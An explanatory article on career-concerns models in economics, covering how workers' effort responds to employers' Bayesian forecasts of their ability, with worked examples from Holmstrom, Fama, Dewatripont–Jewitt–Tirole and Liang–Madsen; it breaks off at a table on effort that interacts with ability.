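# Career concerns: how being rewarded on a forecast of one's ability shapes effort

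## Who is forecasting whom, and what does each side know?

In economics, career concerns are the incentives that arise because a person's performance today changes what others believe about her ability, and so what they will pay her later. For example, a newly hired engineer earns the same salary in her first year however well she works. Her second-year salary will be whatever employers then believe she can produce, because a company that offers less will lose her to another. She therefore has a reason to work hard now, though nobody has promised her anything for it. Economists study how strong this incentive is and whether it leads to the right amount of work.

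The same structure appears outside employment. Liang and Madsen (2020), in *Data and Incentives*, describe a car insurer that uses a driver's past claims to predict her future ones, and a bank that uses a cardholder's repayments to judge her creditworthiness. The driver can take more care and the cardholder can spend more prudently, and both benefit from a favourable forecast. Economists call the person being assessed the agent and whoever makes the forecast the principal. The principal may be one employer, a lender or a whole labour market.

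### The order of moves

The basic model treats the outcome of the agent's work as a sum:

Y = θ + a + ε

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability, also called her type, which is the lasting quality the principal wants to predict. Her effort is a. The last term, ε (epsilon), is noise, an influence that averages zero and does not affect future performance. It might be a supplier's failure for the engineer or a winter of bad roads for the driver.

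Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, give a two-period version. In the first period, the agent receives a fixed wage and chooses how much effort to make, though she dislikes effort. In the second, employers observe the outcome of the first, revise their opinion of her ability and compete to hire her, which raises her wage to what they expect her to produce. She makes no effort in this last period because no later employer will judge her on it, and the noise in her output that period averages zero. Her expected output, and therefore her wage, equals her expected ability. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, notes that a reputational incentive needs at least two periods and that the two-period model is still the standard one in the field.

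Neither the agent nor the employers know the agent's ability, θ, and they start with the same beliefs about it. Only the agent sees her effort. Everyone sees output, Y, but it combines ability, effort and luck, so employers have to guess how much each contributed. They pay only for ability. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) covers markets that may also value effort, and treats the usual career-concerns model as the special case in which they do not.

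Career concerns motivate effort only if θ is uncertain. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, the founding paper of the subject, Holmstrom (1999) points out that a manager whose characteristics everyone already knew would have no incentive to work, however many periods lay ahead, because employers would learn nothing new about his future performance from his current results. A stronger assumption is that the agent knows as little about θ as her employers do. This is more plausible for a newcomer than for someone with twenty years in the trade, and Holmstrom allowed that a manager might know more about his talent than his firm does.

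No contract ties pay to Y either. Dewatripont and colleagues assume that everyone can observe performance but nobody can describe it beforehand in terms a formal contract could use. This is plausible for much professional work, where colleagues and competitors can recognise a good design but could not have specified it in advance. Dewatripont and colleagues think career concerns are especially strong in government, where formal incentive schemes are often crude.

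### How employers read the outcome

The employers begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the values θ might take. After observing Y, they use Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, in which the probability of each value of θ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed outcome if θ had that value. Their forecast is the mean of the posterior.

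Usually the posterior has no simple formula. It does have one when ability and noise both follow normal, bell-shaped distributions. Let ability have mean μ and variance σ_θ², and let noise have variance σ_ε². Since the employers cannot see effort, they assume some level of it, the conjectured effort a*, and subtract that from the outcome. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls the remainder, Y − a*, the de-biased signal. The forecast is a weighted average of the prior mean and this remainder:

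forecast = (1 − w) × μ + w × (Y − a*), where w = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

Suppose engineers with this one's background produce work worth 60 thousand dollars a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 thousand, and luck has a standard deviation of 20 thousand. In thousands, the variances are 100 and 400, so w is 100/500, or one fifth. Employers expect effort to add 5. Her work in the first year is worth 85. They subtract the 5, which leaves 80, or 20 above the average. They attribute a fifth of that surplus to ability and the rest to luck, so their forecast, and her wage for the second year, is 64. The employers are also slightly more certain about her, as the standard deviation of their belief falls from 10 to just under 9. With normal distributions, it would have fallen by the same amount after a bad year.

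The weight w is the slope of the forecast, or how much the forecast rises when the outcome rises by one unit. It is large when employers know little about the agent beforehand and when luck has little effect on the outcome. The forecast also depends on the employers' conjecture about her effort. If they had expected no effort, they would have taken the same 85 as better news about her ability and forecast 65.

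Before the outcome is in, the employers expect their later forecast to be 60, the same as their current one. If they expected to revise it upward, they should already have done so. (Economists call this the martingale property of beliefs.) The engineer expects the same forecast only if her effort really is 5. If she secretly puts in more, Liang and Madsen explain, she and her employers no longer agree on how the outcome relates to her ability. She knows that extra effort has inflated the outcome and they do not, so she expects their forecast to come out above 60. Her whole incentive comes from this difference between what she expects and what they expect.

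### A conjecture that holds up

The employers can work out a*, the effort they expect from the agent, because they know how much she dislikes effort and how they will interpret the outcome. Their conjecture is an equilibrium if, when they expect a*, the agent has no reason to choose any other level of effort.

Suppose an effort of a costs the engineer the equivalent of a²/50 thousand dollars, and ignore any discounting of next year's pay. A conjecture of zero would be wrong, because the first units of effort cost her almost nothing and each adds a fifth of a unit to her expected wage. Only a conjecture of 5 is correct, because at that effort the cost of one more unit equals the fifth of a unit it adds to her expected wage. Dewatripont and colleagues attribute this uniqueness to effort and ability adding together; where each makes the other more productive, more than one conjecture can be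 correct.

Economists in this field normally consider only equilibria in which the agent chooses a single level of effort. The reason, according to Liang and Madsen, is that if she chose at random between working hard and coasting, the principal might attribute a very good outcome to hard work, so a higher outcome would no longer guarantee a higher forecast.

In equilibrium, employers correctly infer effort even though they never observe it. Holmstrom notes that once the market has inferred effort, observing Y is as informative as observing θ + ε directly.

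### Fama's claim

The idea grew out of an old worry that managers of large corporations could slack, because shareholders who spread their money over many firms have little reason to watch the managers of any one firm. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the labour market restrains managers because a manager's record affects his future wages, whether at his present firm or another. He argued that this can amount to "full ex post settling up", in which the manager eventually bears the whole cost of his own slacking, even if no contract requires it.

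Fama gave three sufficient conditions. First, managers' talents and their taste for an easy life must be uncertain and liable to change, so that the market has to judge them partly by performance. Second, the market must use that information rationally. Third, wage revisions must be large enough to cancel the gain from shirking. Fama conceded that the last condition, stated so generally, "amounts to assuming the desired result", and he gave examples to make it concrete.

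In the most precise of these models, a manager's expected output drifts at random from year to year and is measured with noise, and his wage always equals the market's current estimate of it. Suppose next year's wage reflects a fifth of this year's measured output. The wage of the year after reflects 16 per cent of it, the following one 12.8 per cent, and so on, with the shares summing to one. If interest rates are zero and his career is long enough, the manager eventually receives the full value of what he produced, so he gains nothing by shirking. Fama noted that the argument weakens for a manager near retirement. He also thought the incentive could be too strong, as for young economists, whose future earnings may rise by more than a good article is worth to any publisher.

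Holmstrom wrote down the explicit model of hidden effort that Fama's argument lacked, in April 1982, for an unpublished volume in honour of the rector of a Helsinki business school. The *Review of Economic Studies* printed the paper in 1999 with only minor technical corrections, after other economists had been using its approach for years. Holmstrom found that Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow assumptions.

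### Signalling, jamming and contracts

Career concerns are easy to confuse with signaling, another well-known account of employers who cannot see ability. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), the worker knows her own ability and buys something visible to prove it. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education doesn't change what either group produces, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and they set wages to match. The more productive workers get 1.5 units, because that costs them 0.75 and raises their wages by 1. The others get none, because the same raise would cost them 1.5. Experience therefore confirms what the employers believed.

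In Spence's model too, workers' behaviour confirms employers' beliefs in equilibrium, but the mechanism differs. Education separates more able workers from less able ones because employers can see it and less able workers find it harder to acquire. In the career-concerns model, employers cannot see effort, and the engineer knows no more about her ability than they do, so they learn about it only from the outcome of her work. She would work just as hard whether her true θ were 50 or 70, because she does not know which it is.

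What she does instead is called signal jamming, a term from Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*. In their model, a new firm uses its current profit to judge whether it has a future in a market, and the established firm, about which there is nothing left to learn, acts to interfere with that inference. Holmstrom thought the name apt for career concerns too, since the agent also tries to influence what someone else infers from a noisy result. The name can mislead because jamming a radio signal makes it harder to hear, whereas equilibrium effort in the basic model leaves the outcome exactly as informative as before, since employers subtract the right amount.

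When pay is tied to performance through a bonus or commission, employer and employee agree in advance on how steeply it rises with results, and the employer can make it steeper if she wants more effort. Nobody chooses the slope with career concerns, because it depends on how much employers already know about the worker's ability and how much luck there is in the work. A commission on a fluke sale is due in full even if everyone knows it was a fluke, but employers who recognise the fluke will not raise their forecast of the seller's ability. Real jobs often combine the two kinds of reward, and *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) examines a model of this sort, which Gibbons and Murphy had studied in 1992.

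### Two meanings of "distorted" effort

Writers on career concerns often say that an agent distorts her effort, which can mean two different things. Liang and Madsen use the phrase for effort that deviates from the level the principal expects. No such deviation occurs in equilibrium, where the engineer's employers expect 5 and she supplies 5. The temptation to deviate still matters, because a* must be the level at which that temptation balances the cost of giving in to it.

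The other meaning compares equilibrium effort with efficient effort. In Holmstrom's model, effort is efficient when one more unit costs the agent exactly what it adds to output. Each unit of the engineer's effort adds one unit of output, so given her costs the efficient level is 25, where the last unit of effort also costs her one unit. She supplies only 5, a fifth of the efficient level, even though her employers foresee her effort perfectly and she has no wish to change it.

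Effort can also exceed the efficient amount. Holmstrom compares this to students who work hard for grades when the work has no productive value. If effort only improves the measured result, the efficient amount is zero, so any effort is too much, even when everyone who reads the grades has correctly accounted for it.

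## Why does the agent work hard when the principal is not fooled?

In the only equilibrium, the engineer keeps working even though employers correctly guess how hard she works and subtract that amount from her results. Her effort is a burden to her and gains her nothing on average. The two-period model with normal distributions is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows why she doesn't stop.

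### Solving the model

Ability and noise again follow normal distributions. The agent's payoff is the principal's forecast of her ability minus the disutility of her effort a, which is now a²/2. Liang solves the model in this form.

The principal's forecast is the same weighted average as before, with its slope now written b:

forecast = (1 − b) × μ + b × (Y − a*), where b = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

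Now take the agent's point of view. She knows that Y = θ + a + ε, where a is the effort she really makes. She knows neither θ nor ε, but they average μ and zero, so she expects an outcome of μ + a. After the principal's subtraction, she expects a remainder of μ + a − a*. Putting this into the formula gives

her expected forecast = (1 − b) × μ + b × (μ + a − a*) = μ + b × (a − a*)

and, once she deducts the cost of effort,

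her expected payoff = μ + b × (a − a*) − a²/2

One more unit of effort raises the agent's expected forecast by b and costs her a, her current level of effort. She gains from working harder as long as a is below b and loses once a is above it, so her best effort is exactly b. The principal's conjecture, a*, lowers her payoff by b × a* whatever she does, so it does not affect this choice. A principal who understands her problem therefore holds the correct conjecture, a* = b. Liang notes that this equilibrium is unique because the agent's payoff is strictly concave in effort, so it has a single peak.

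The model uses a quadratic cost for convenience. Liang and Madsen show that any strictly convex cost still gives a single equilibrium effort, which rises with the marginal value of effort. Yildirim writes the cost as a²/(2γ), where a larger γ means a lower cost of effort. With this cost, the solution to the model above becomes γ × b. The engineer's cost of a²/50 corresponds to γ = 25, so with a slope of one fifth her effort is 5.

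The assumption that effort adds to ability matters more. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* points out that if effort changed how much the outcome reveals about ability, the market's expectations about effort would alter the agent's incentive. The agent's choice would then depend on the conjecture a*, which it does not when effort is additive.

### Two beliefs about one outcome

Liang writes the agent's expected forecast as one expectation inside another:

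E^a[ E^a*(θ | Y) ]

The inner expectation is the principal's forecast of θ, which assumes that effort is a*. The outer expectation is the agent's average of that forecast over all possible outcomes, given her true effort a. The martingale property guarantees that this average equals μ only if both expectations use the same probabilities, so her average can differ from μ when a differs from a*.

In *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, Heinsalu (2018) traces the disagreement between the market and the manager to a single term, a − a*, which is the difference between actual and expected effort. The market subtracts expected effort from output and takes the remainder, Y − a*, to be ability plus noise, while the manager knows that it also contains a − a*.

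Suppose both variances equal 1, so that b = 0.5, and let average ability be 2. The principal expects an effort of 0.5 and therefore an outcome of 2.5. The agent secretly makes an effort of 1, so she expects an outcome of 3. If the outcome is 3, the principal sees a surplus of 0.5, attributes half of it to ability and half to luck, and forecasts an ability of 2.25. The principal has applied Bayes' rule correctly but assumed the wrong effort. Before the outcome, the principal expected the forecast to average 2, while the agent expected it to average 2.25.

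If a thousand agents did this at once, employers would pay them 2.25 on average in the second period for work worth 2. The employers would eventually notice and start subtracting more. The model leaves out this trial and error because it assumes a correct conjecture from the start, but employers might arrive at one this way.

A difference in beliefs about effort drives her to work, and it would remain even if she knew her own ability. She would then expect a forecast of (1 − b) × μ + b × (θ + a − a*), which still rises by b for each unit of effort, so she would work just as hard. Liang and Madsen note that their results survive this kind of private knowledge whenever the forecast is a linear function of the outcome, as it is here. The assumption that she knows no more about her talent than her employers do therefore matters less in this version of the model than it seems.

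### Why zero effort is not an equilibrium

Keep both variances at 1, and suppose employers expect an effort of 0.5. The agent's prospects at three levels of effort are as follows.

| Her effort | Expected forecast | Cost of effort | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | μ − 0.25 | 0 | μ − 0.25 |
| 0.5 | μ | 0.125 | μ − 0.125 |
| 1 | μ + 0.25 | 0.5 | μ − 0.25 |

She does best with an effort of 0.5, although this leaves her expected forecast at μ, the same as if nobody could make any effort. If she stops working, she avoids 0.125 in disutility from effort but lowers her expected forecast by 0.25. If she doubles her effort, she raises her expected forecast by 0.25 but adds 0.375 in disutility.

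The agent would prefer that employers expected no effort and she made none, since her payoff would then be μ. But if employers expected no effort, they would subtract nothing from her output when forecasting her ability. An effort of 0.5 would then raise the expected forecast by 0.25 with a disutility of 0.125, giving her a payoff of μ + 0.125. She would therefore work, and the employers' conjecture would be wrong. A conjecture of 1 would also be wrong. She would still choose 0.5, because the disutility of the last half unit would exceed the gain in her forecast, and employers would underrate her by 0.25 on average.

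The same puzzle came up in a dispute over whether concern for the share price makes company managers short-sighted. Many economists argued that it could not, because investors are unlikely to be fooled systematically by inflated earnings, and a manager who gives up good investments to raise this year's profit will therefore only lower the share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, agreed that investors are not fooled but argued that managers can still be short-sighted. In the model, investors expect some inflation and discount reported earnings accordingly. They would apply the same discount to a manager who reported honestly, and so would undervalue his firm.

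Employers' guess about the manager's effort, a*, does not change with her actual effort, a, because they cannot see it. The mistaken argument depends on the guess changing with her effort. If employers could see her effort, they would subtract a from her output instead of a*. The expected forecast of her ability would then be μ however hard she worked, so she would choose to do nothing. In this model, she works only because employers cannot see her effort, and perfect monitoring would remove her incentive unless employers also began to pay for effort directly.

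Stein compares the managers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. The comparison fits Stein's case well because inflating earnings wastes good investments and benefits nobody on average. It fits ordinary work less well because the effort the agent would rather avoid also produces something.

### The rat race

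In equilibrium, employers subtract the right amount for effort, so their forecast of ability is the same as if effort were impossible, and effort doesn't lead them to overpay or underpay anyone.

If the agent worked less, employers would still subtract the effort they expect, a*, from the outcome and attribute part of the shortfall to low ability. Holmstrom describes the manager as "trapped in supplying the equilibrium level" and compares his situation to a rat race. He also calls labour a substitute for ability, because an employer who sees only the outcome cannot tell how much of it came from each.

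Who loses from this depends on the first-period wage. In the 2020 version of their paper, Liang and Madsen at first hold that wage fixed. More equilibrium effort then lowers the agent's payoff, because the principal infers the effort and corrects for it. Society can still gain. At an effort of 0.5, the agent bears a cost of 0.125 but output rises by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.375.

In Holmstrom's model the agent can share in that gain, because competing employers pay her in advance for everything they expect her to produce, including the product of her effort. With the numbers above, she would receive an extra 0.5 in the first period for work that costs her 0.125. Liang and Madsen observe that such payments do not change equilibrium effort. The payments depend on a*, the effort employers expect, and the agent has already secured them when she decides how hard to work. She may therefore be better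 off over her whole career than if employers expected no effort and she made none, but once paid, she may still wish she could stop working for the period without employers noticing.

### Noise and prior uncertainty

Because a* = b, the agent works less when outcomes are noisier. If the variance of noise rises from 1 to 3, b falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and effort falls to 0.25. A unit of effort still adds a full unit to the outcome, but employers now attribute three quarters of any surprise to luck, so the agent gets credit for only a quarter of what she adds. If the first-period wage is fixed, her net payoff rises from μ − 0.125 to about μ − 0.03, while expected output falls by 0.25. An agent and an employer may therefore disagree about whether to measure performance more accurately.

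Greater uncertainty about ability raises effort, whereas noise lowers it. If the variance of ability is 3 and that of noise is 1, effort rises to 0.75, because employers who know little about someone revise their opinion a great deal after one result. Liang sums up both effects by saying that manipulating a signal is less valuable when the signal is noisier and more valuable when it is about something more uncertain.

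The incentive depends only on the ratio of the variance in talent to the variance in luck. It can be just as strong in a trade where both vary widely as in one where both vary little.

Effort approaches zero as the variance of ability does, which is Holmstrom's case of the manager whose ability everyone already knows. As the variance of noise goes to zero, b approaches 1, because employers can subtract a* from the outcome and infer ability almost exactly. The agent then receives nearly the full value of each unit she adds, so her effort approaches its efficient level, which is 1 for this cost function.

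As noise grows without limit, effort falls towards zero, but only if the agent dislikes even the first units of effort. Heinsalu, whose note corrects several errors in Holmstrom's mathematics, states this condition explicitly for a long career. If a manager doesn't mind working up to some level k, his effort falls only to k. Many people would do some work without any incentive, so it is safer to read the model as a theory of the effort they would rather not make.

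A stronger incentive also makes the wage riskier. Employers revise their opinions more, up or down, when the measure is more accurate. Before the outcome is known, the variance of the forecast is b × σ_θ². With an ability variance of 1, that is 0.5 when the noise variance is 1 and 0.25 when it is 3. The agent in this model is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average wage, so the risk does not make her worse off. Real workers usually dislike risk, and Holmstrom concedes that career concerns give a manager no protection against it.

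### How much the agent cares about reputation

So far one unit of forecast has been worth exactly as much to the agent as one unit of effort cost. That is arbitrary. Effort is unpleasant now, while a reputation pays later and may pay for decades. Liang and Madsen allow for this by giving the forecast a weight of β, between 0 and 1, and the cost of effort a weight of 1 − β:

her expected payoff = β × (expected forecast) − (1 − β) × a²/2

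One more unit of effort is now worth β × b to her and costs her (1 − β) × a. Setting the two equal gives

effort = b × β / (1 − β)

At β = 0.5 this is the earlier result, a* = b. As β approaches 1, effort grows without limit. The efficient level stays at 1, because Liang and Madsen measure welfare as output minus the unweighted cost of effort. They leave the agent's reputation out of the sum, since her forecast averages μ in equilibrium however hard she works. With both variances equal to 1, the results are these:

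| Weight on reputation (β) | Effort | Output from effort minus its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | −5.6 |

Effort exceeds the efficient level when β is above 2/3. At β = 0.75 the agent supplies 1.5, and society gains no more from her effort than at β = 0.5. Above β = 0.8 her effort costs more than it produces. Employers still correct exactly for her effort in every row of the table.

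How realistic the lower rows are depends on where β comes from. Liang and Madsen take β as given and use it to represent all the later benefits of a good reputation. In Holmstrom's long-career model, the corresponding weight comes from discounting future wages, and steady-state effort never exceeds the efficient level. The agent therefore overworks only if a reputation is worth more to her than the output her effort adds.

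In that case, a noisier measure of performance can help. At β = 0.75, raising the variance of noise from 1 to 3 cuts effort from 1.5 to 0.75 and increases the net gain from 0.375 to about 0.47. At β = 0.5, the same change reduces the net gain from 0.375 to about 0.22.

The efficient level of effort changes if effort also builds skill or if some of it is only for show. Suppose each unit of effort teaches the agent skills that raise her later output by 0.2. Efficient effort is then 1.2 under Liang and Madsen's formula. If instead half of her effort is only for show, efficient effort is 0.5. Her equilibrium effort is the same in both cases. Employers pay her for the skill they assume she has gained, which depends on a*, so she earns nothing extra by learning more than they assume.

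## What sets the incentive when ability and noise are not normally distributed?

With normal distributions, the forecast rises by b for each extra unit of output, at every level of output. Under most other distributions the forecast follows a curve, so an extra unit may change it a great deal in the middle of the range and hardly at all at the ends. The agent has to choose her effort before she knows where in that range her output will fall.

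### The average slope of the forecast

Let X stand for θ + ε, which is what the outcome would be without any effort, and let f be its probability density. Let m(x) be the principal's forecast of ability when X equals x. The principal takes the remainder Y − a* to be X, when it is really X + (a − a*), so

her expected forecast = ∫ m(x + a − a*) f(x) dx

Extra effort moves every possible outcome along the forecast curve by the same distance. Differentiating with respect to a, and then setting a equal to a*, gives

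marginal value of effort = ∫ m′(x) f(x) dx = E[m′(X)]

The incentive is the average slope of the forecast across all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the forecast rises by 0.6 per unit among poor outcomes and by 0.2 among good ones, and the two are equally likely. A little extra effort is then worth 0.4 per unit to the agent. Liang and Madsen state this rule in the 2024 version of their paper. The rule requires only that the slope exists and is bounded.

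The formula does not depend on the conjecture a*. If the principal expects ten more units of effort and the agent supplies them, output rises by ten and the principal subtracts ten more, so the forecast of her ability is unchanged. The marginal value of effort is therefore a single number that depends only on the distributions of ability and noise. Only one level of effort has a marginal cost equal to that number, so there is only one candidate for equilibrium.

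### The same value as a covariance

Extra effort can also be thought of as making some outcomes more likely and others less likely, while the forecast attached to each outcome stays the same. The score measures this change. It is the rate at which the logarithm of an outcome's probability density rises with effort:

s(x) = −f′(x) / f(x)

Yildirim describes an outcome with a positive score as a sign of slightly more effort than expected, and one with a negative score as a sign of less. The score averages zero.

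Integration by parts connects the score to the average slope:

∫ m′(x) f(x) dx = [m(x) f(x)] − ∫ m(x) f′(x) dx

The term in square brackets is the difference between the values of m(x) f(x) at the two extremes. It is zero whenever the density dies away faster than the forecast grows. In the last term, −f′(x) equals s(x) f(x), by the definition of the score. What remains is the average of m(X) × s(X), and since s averages zero, this is a covariance:

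marginal value of effort = E[m′(X)] = Cov(m(X), s(X))

An agent therefore has a strong incentive when the outcomes that effort makes more likely also lead to a high forecast. Dewatripont and colleagues write the covariance with ability itself, θ, instead of the forecast. The value is the same because the forecast is the average θ among agents with a given outcome.

We can check this with the engineer from the first section. Her X has a mean of 60 and a variance of 500, so the score is (X − 60)/500, and the forecast of her ability is 60 + (X − 60)/5. The covariance of the two is 500 × 1/5 × 1/500 = 1/5, which is the slope found earlier.

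Unlike the average slope, the covariance form still works when an outcome can only be a success or a failure, where the forecast has no slope, and when effort does something other than add to output. Yildirim uses it to design performance ratings. The covariance can also be negative, in which case reputation discourages work. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, employers cannot see a machine operator's output, but they can see the condition of the machine afterwards, which is θ − a + ε. The operator likes work up to a level k, and her disutility from effort a is (k − a)². If nobody inspected the machine, she would choose k. With inspection, employers take wear as a sign of low ability, so the covariance is negative. In the normal case it is −b, and she cuts her effort to k − b/2 to make the machine look well handled.

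### When a better outcome raises the forecast

Depending on the shape of the noise distribution, the forecast can fall as outcomes improve. If it often did, its average slope would be an odd measure of incentives.

As Liang notes, Bayes' rule makes the posterior odds between two possibilities equal to their prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For abilities of 70 and 50, the likelihood ratio after an outcome x is g(x − 70) / g(x − 50), where g is the density of the noise. If this ratio never falls as x rises, a better outcome never lowers the odds of 70 against 50. If the same is true of every pair of abilities, a better outcome never lowers the forecast.

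The ratio behaves this way when the density g is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. A log-concave density has one peak and tails that shrink at least as fast as an exponential curve. The normal, uniform, exponential and logistic distributions are all log-concave. Liang and Madsen take the link between this condition and better forecasts from Milgrom (1981). In the 2020 version of their paper, they add that the likelihood ratio always rises if and only if the noise is strictly log-concave.

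If the density of ability is log-concave too, a better outcome also raises the principal's estimate of the agent's luck. The estimates of ability and luck must add up to X, so each rises by only part of any increase in X. The slope of the ability forecast therefore lies between 0 and 1 at every outcome.

Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large shocks are rare but not negligible, breaks the condition. Consider a salesman whose ability has a mean of 60 thousand dollars and a standard deviation of 10 thousand. In nine years out of ten his luck has a standard deviation of 10 thousand. In the tenth, some freak order or cancellation raises it to 100 thousand. His employers know these odds but not which kind of year he has had. Their forecast depends on how far his result exceeds what they expected:

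| Result above expectation (thousands) | Rise in the forecast (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6 |
| 35 | 13.4 |
| 40 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 0.9 |

Up to about 35 thousand, a better result raises the forecast of the salesman's ability. Beyond that, a freak order becomes a more likely explanation than talent and ordinary luck, so he gets almost no credit for his best year.

Dewatripont and colleagues have a formula that makes this general. When ability is normal, whatever the distribution of the noise,

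forecast = μ + σ_θ² × score

Under Student's t-distribution, a standard choice for heavy-tailed noise, the score shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes more extreme. The forecast therefore returns to μ, and in the limit employers learn nothing about ability from the outcome.

The salesman still has a good reason to work. He cannot know in advance whether a freak order is coming, so his incentive depends on the average slope of the forecast. That slope is about 0.41, because most of his outcomes fall where the curve is steep. If his luck were normal with the same overall variance, the slope would be only 0.08. Employers who can recognise and ignore freak results can give more weight to the rest. The variance of the noise is therefore a poor guide to incentives outside the normal case. When ability is normal, the marginal value of effort is exactly σ_θ² times the Fisher information, which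 is the average squared score.

### Two types of worker

The distribution of ability matters too. Suppose a worker either has a certain skill, in which case θ = 1, or lacks it, in which case θ = 0, and that both are equally likely. The noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The forecast is then the probability that she has the skill. Bayes' rule gives

m(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − ½)/σ²))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at x = ½. Its slope is

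m′(x) = m(x) × (1 − m(x)) / σ²

With normal noise, the slope is the variance of ability that remains after the principal has seen the outcome, divided by the variance of the noise. This holds for any distribution of ability.

The marginal value of effort is the average of the slope over outcomes. The last column of the table below shows what this value would be if ability were normal with the same variance, 0.25.

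| Standard deviation of noise | Marginal value, two types | Marginal value, normal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.96 |

When noise is large, the two columns match closely, so the normal model is a good approximation. As noise shrinks, the incentive always rises if ability is normally distributed, but with two types it peaks at about 0.48, when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and then falls sharply.

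Less noise makes the principal respond more to an outcome that leaves her in doubt, but it also makes such outcomes rarer. When the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its variance falls to a quarter, which alone would quadruple the slope. But the remaining variance of ability falls proportionally more, from 0.112 to 0.017 on average, so the average slope falls. At 0.25, the slope is 4 at x = ½, but only about one outcome in twenty falls between 0.4 and 0.6. Most outcomes fall near 0 or 1, where the slope is about 0.005 because the principal is already almost certain which type she is dealing with and a slightly better result barely changes her estimate.

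The covariance between the forecast and the score is also close to zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, outcomes of 0.1 and 1.1 are both evidence of slightly more effort than expected, and both have a score of 10. Yet the forecast is almost 0 for the first and almost 1 for the second. Forecasts vary a great deal across workers, but the variation is almost unrelated to the score.

The earlier result that slopes lie between 0 and 1 requires log-concave ability. A distribution concentrated on two separate points is not log-concave, so a slope of 4 is possible. At a noise level of 0.25, a worker whose outcome is 0.4 looks like an unskilled worker who had good luck, and the principal estimates her luck at +0.23. At 0.6 she looks like a skilled worker who had bad luck, and the estimate is −0.23. The extra 0.2 of output raises the forecast of her ability by 0.66, because the principal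 also lowers the estimate of her luck by 0.46. The forecast of ability still never falls as output rises, since the noise is normal.

### When the first-order condition fails

Economists usually find equilibrium effort from the first-order condition that the marginal value of effort equals its marginal cost. If effort a costs a²/2 and reputation and cost have equal weight, the figures in the table are also the effort levels that satisfy this condition. At a noise level of 0.1, effort would be 0.00002.

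Suppose the principal expects that, and the worker makes an effort of 0.7 instead. If she has the skill, she gains almost nothing, because the forecast of her ability was already close to 1. If she lacks it, her outcome will be around 0.7, which is much closer to what the principal expects from a skilled worker than from an unskilled one, and the expected forecast rises from almost 0 to about 0.98. She does not know which type she is, so from her point of view the expected forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The effort costs her 0.245, so her net gain is about 0.24.

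This does not show up in the first-order condition, which covers only small changes in effort. A small increase moves the outcome along the flat part of the curve and earns the worker nothing. The effort level that satisfies the condition is therefore a local maximum of the worker's payoff, but the payoff is higher at a much greater effort level, which moves the outcome past the steep part of the curve.

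Effort of 0.00002 is therefore not an equilibrium when the noise is 0.1. No other fixed level is either, because any equilibrium with a single level of effort must satisfy the first-order condition. If the game has an equilibrium at all, the worker must choose her effort at random, and the principal can no longer subtract a known amount from the outcome. The formula for the marginal value then no longer describes her effort, so the last row of the table does not show that precise measurement makes people idle.

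The other rows do describe equilibria, though the one at a noise level of 0.25 does so only narrowly. There, a worker who raises her effort from 0.27 to 0.77 gains 0.25 from the higher expected forecast and loses about 0.26 from the extra effort. No other deviation makes her better off either. At a noise level of 0.2, the first-order condition gives an effort of about 0.12. Adding half a unit still gains her 0.25 but now loses her only 0.18, so this is no longer an equilibrium. A greater concern for reputation also eliminates the equilibrium. At a noise level of 0.25, raising the weight on reputation from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough.

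Economists ensure that the first-order condition identifies the equilibrium by assuming that the cost of effort curves upwards enough. In their 2020 version, Liang and Madsen require the marginal cost to rise with effort faster than the slope of the forecast ever does. In the 2024 version, they simply assume that the first-order condition identifies the equilibrium. Yildirim gives a weaker requirement, which compares the cost with the curvature of the expected forecast, averaged over luck and ability. It holds when effort is costly enough, provided the curvature has a limit. With normal distributions it always holds, because the forecast is a straight line.

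In the two-type example, the stricter requirement holds when the standard deviation of the noise is above about 0.56. At 0.5, only Yildirim's version holds. At 0.25, both fail but the equilibrium still holds, so the requirements are sufficient but not necessary. When they fail, confirming the equilibrium requires calculating the agent's payoff from large deviations as well as small ones. The equilibrium is most at risk when ability falls into distinct groups, measurement is precise and the burden of effort is small relative to the distance between the groups.

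When the forecast is not linear, an agent's knowledge of her own ability may also change how hard she works, as Liang and Madsen warn. For example, a worker who knew she had the skill would not make the deviation of 0.7, but one who knew she lacked the skill would gain nearly a full unit from it.

### When effort changes what the outcome reveals

So far we have assumed that effort adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, but it often adds more for able people. An hour of practice may help a gifted pianist more than an ordinary one, and if neither practises, their performances may sound much alike. In such cases, employers learn about ability from the outcome only if they think the worker has tried.

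*Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* describes such a case, in which a project either succeeds or fails. Suppose that half of all workers are able and that the chances of success are as follows.

| | Able worker | Other worker |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shirks | 0.3 | 0.3 |

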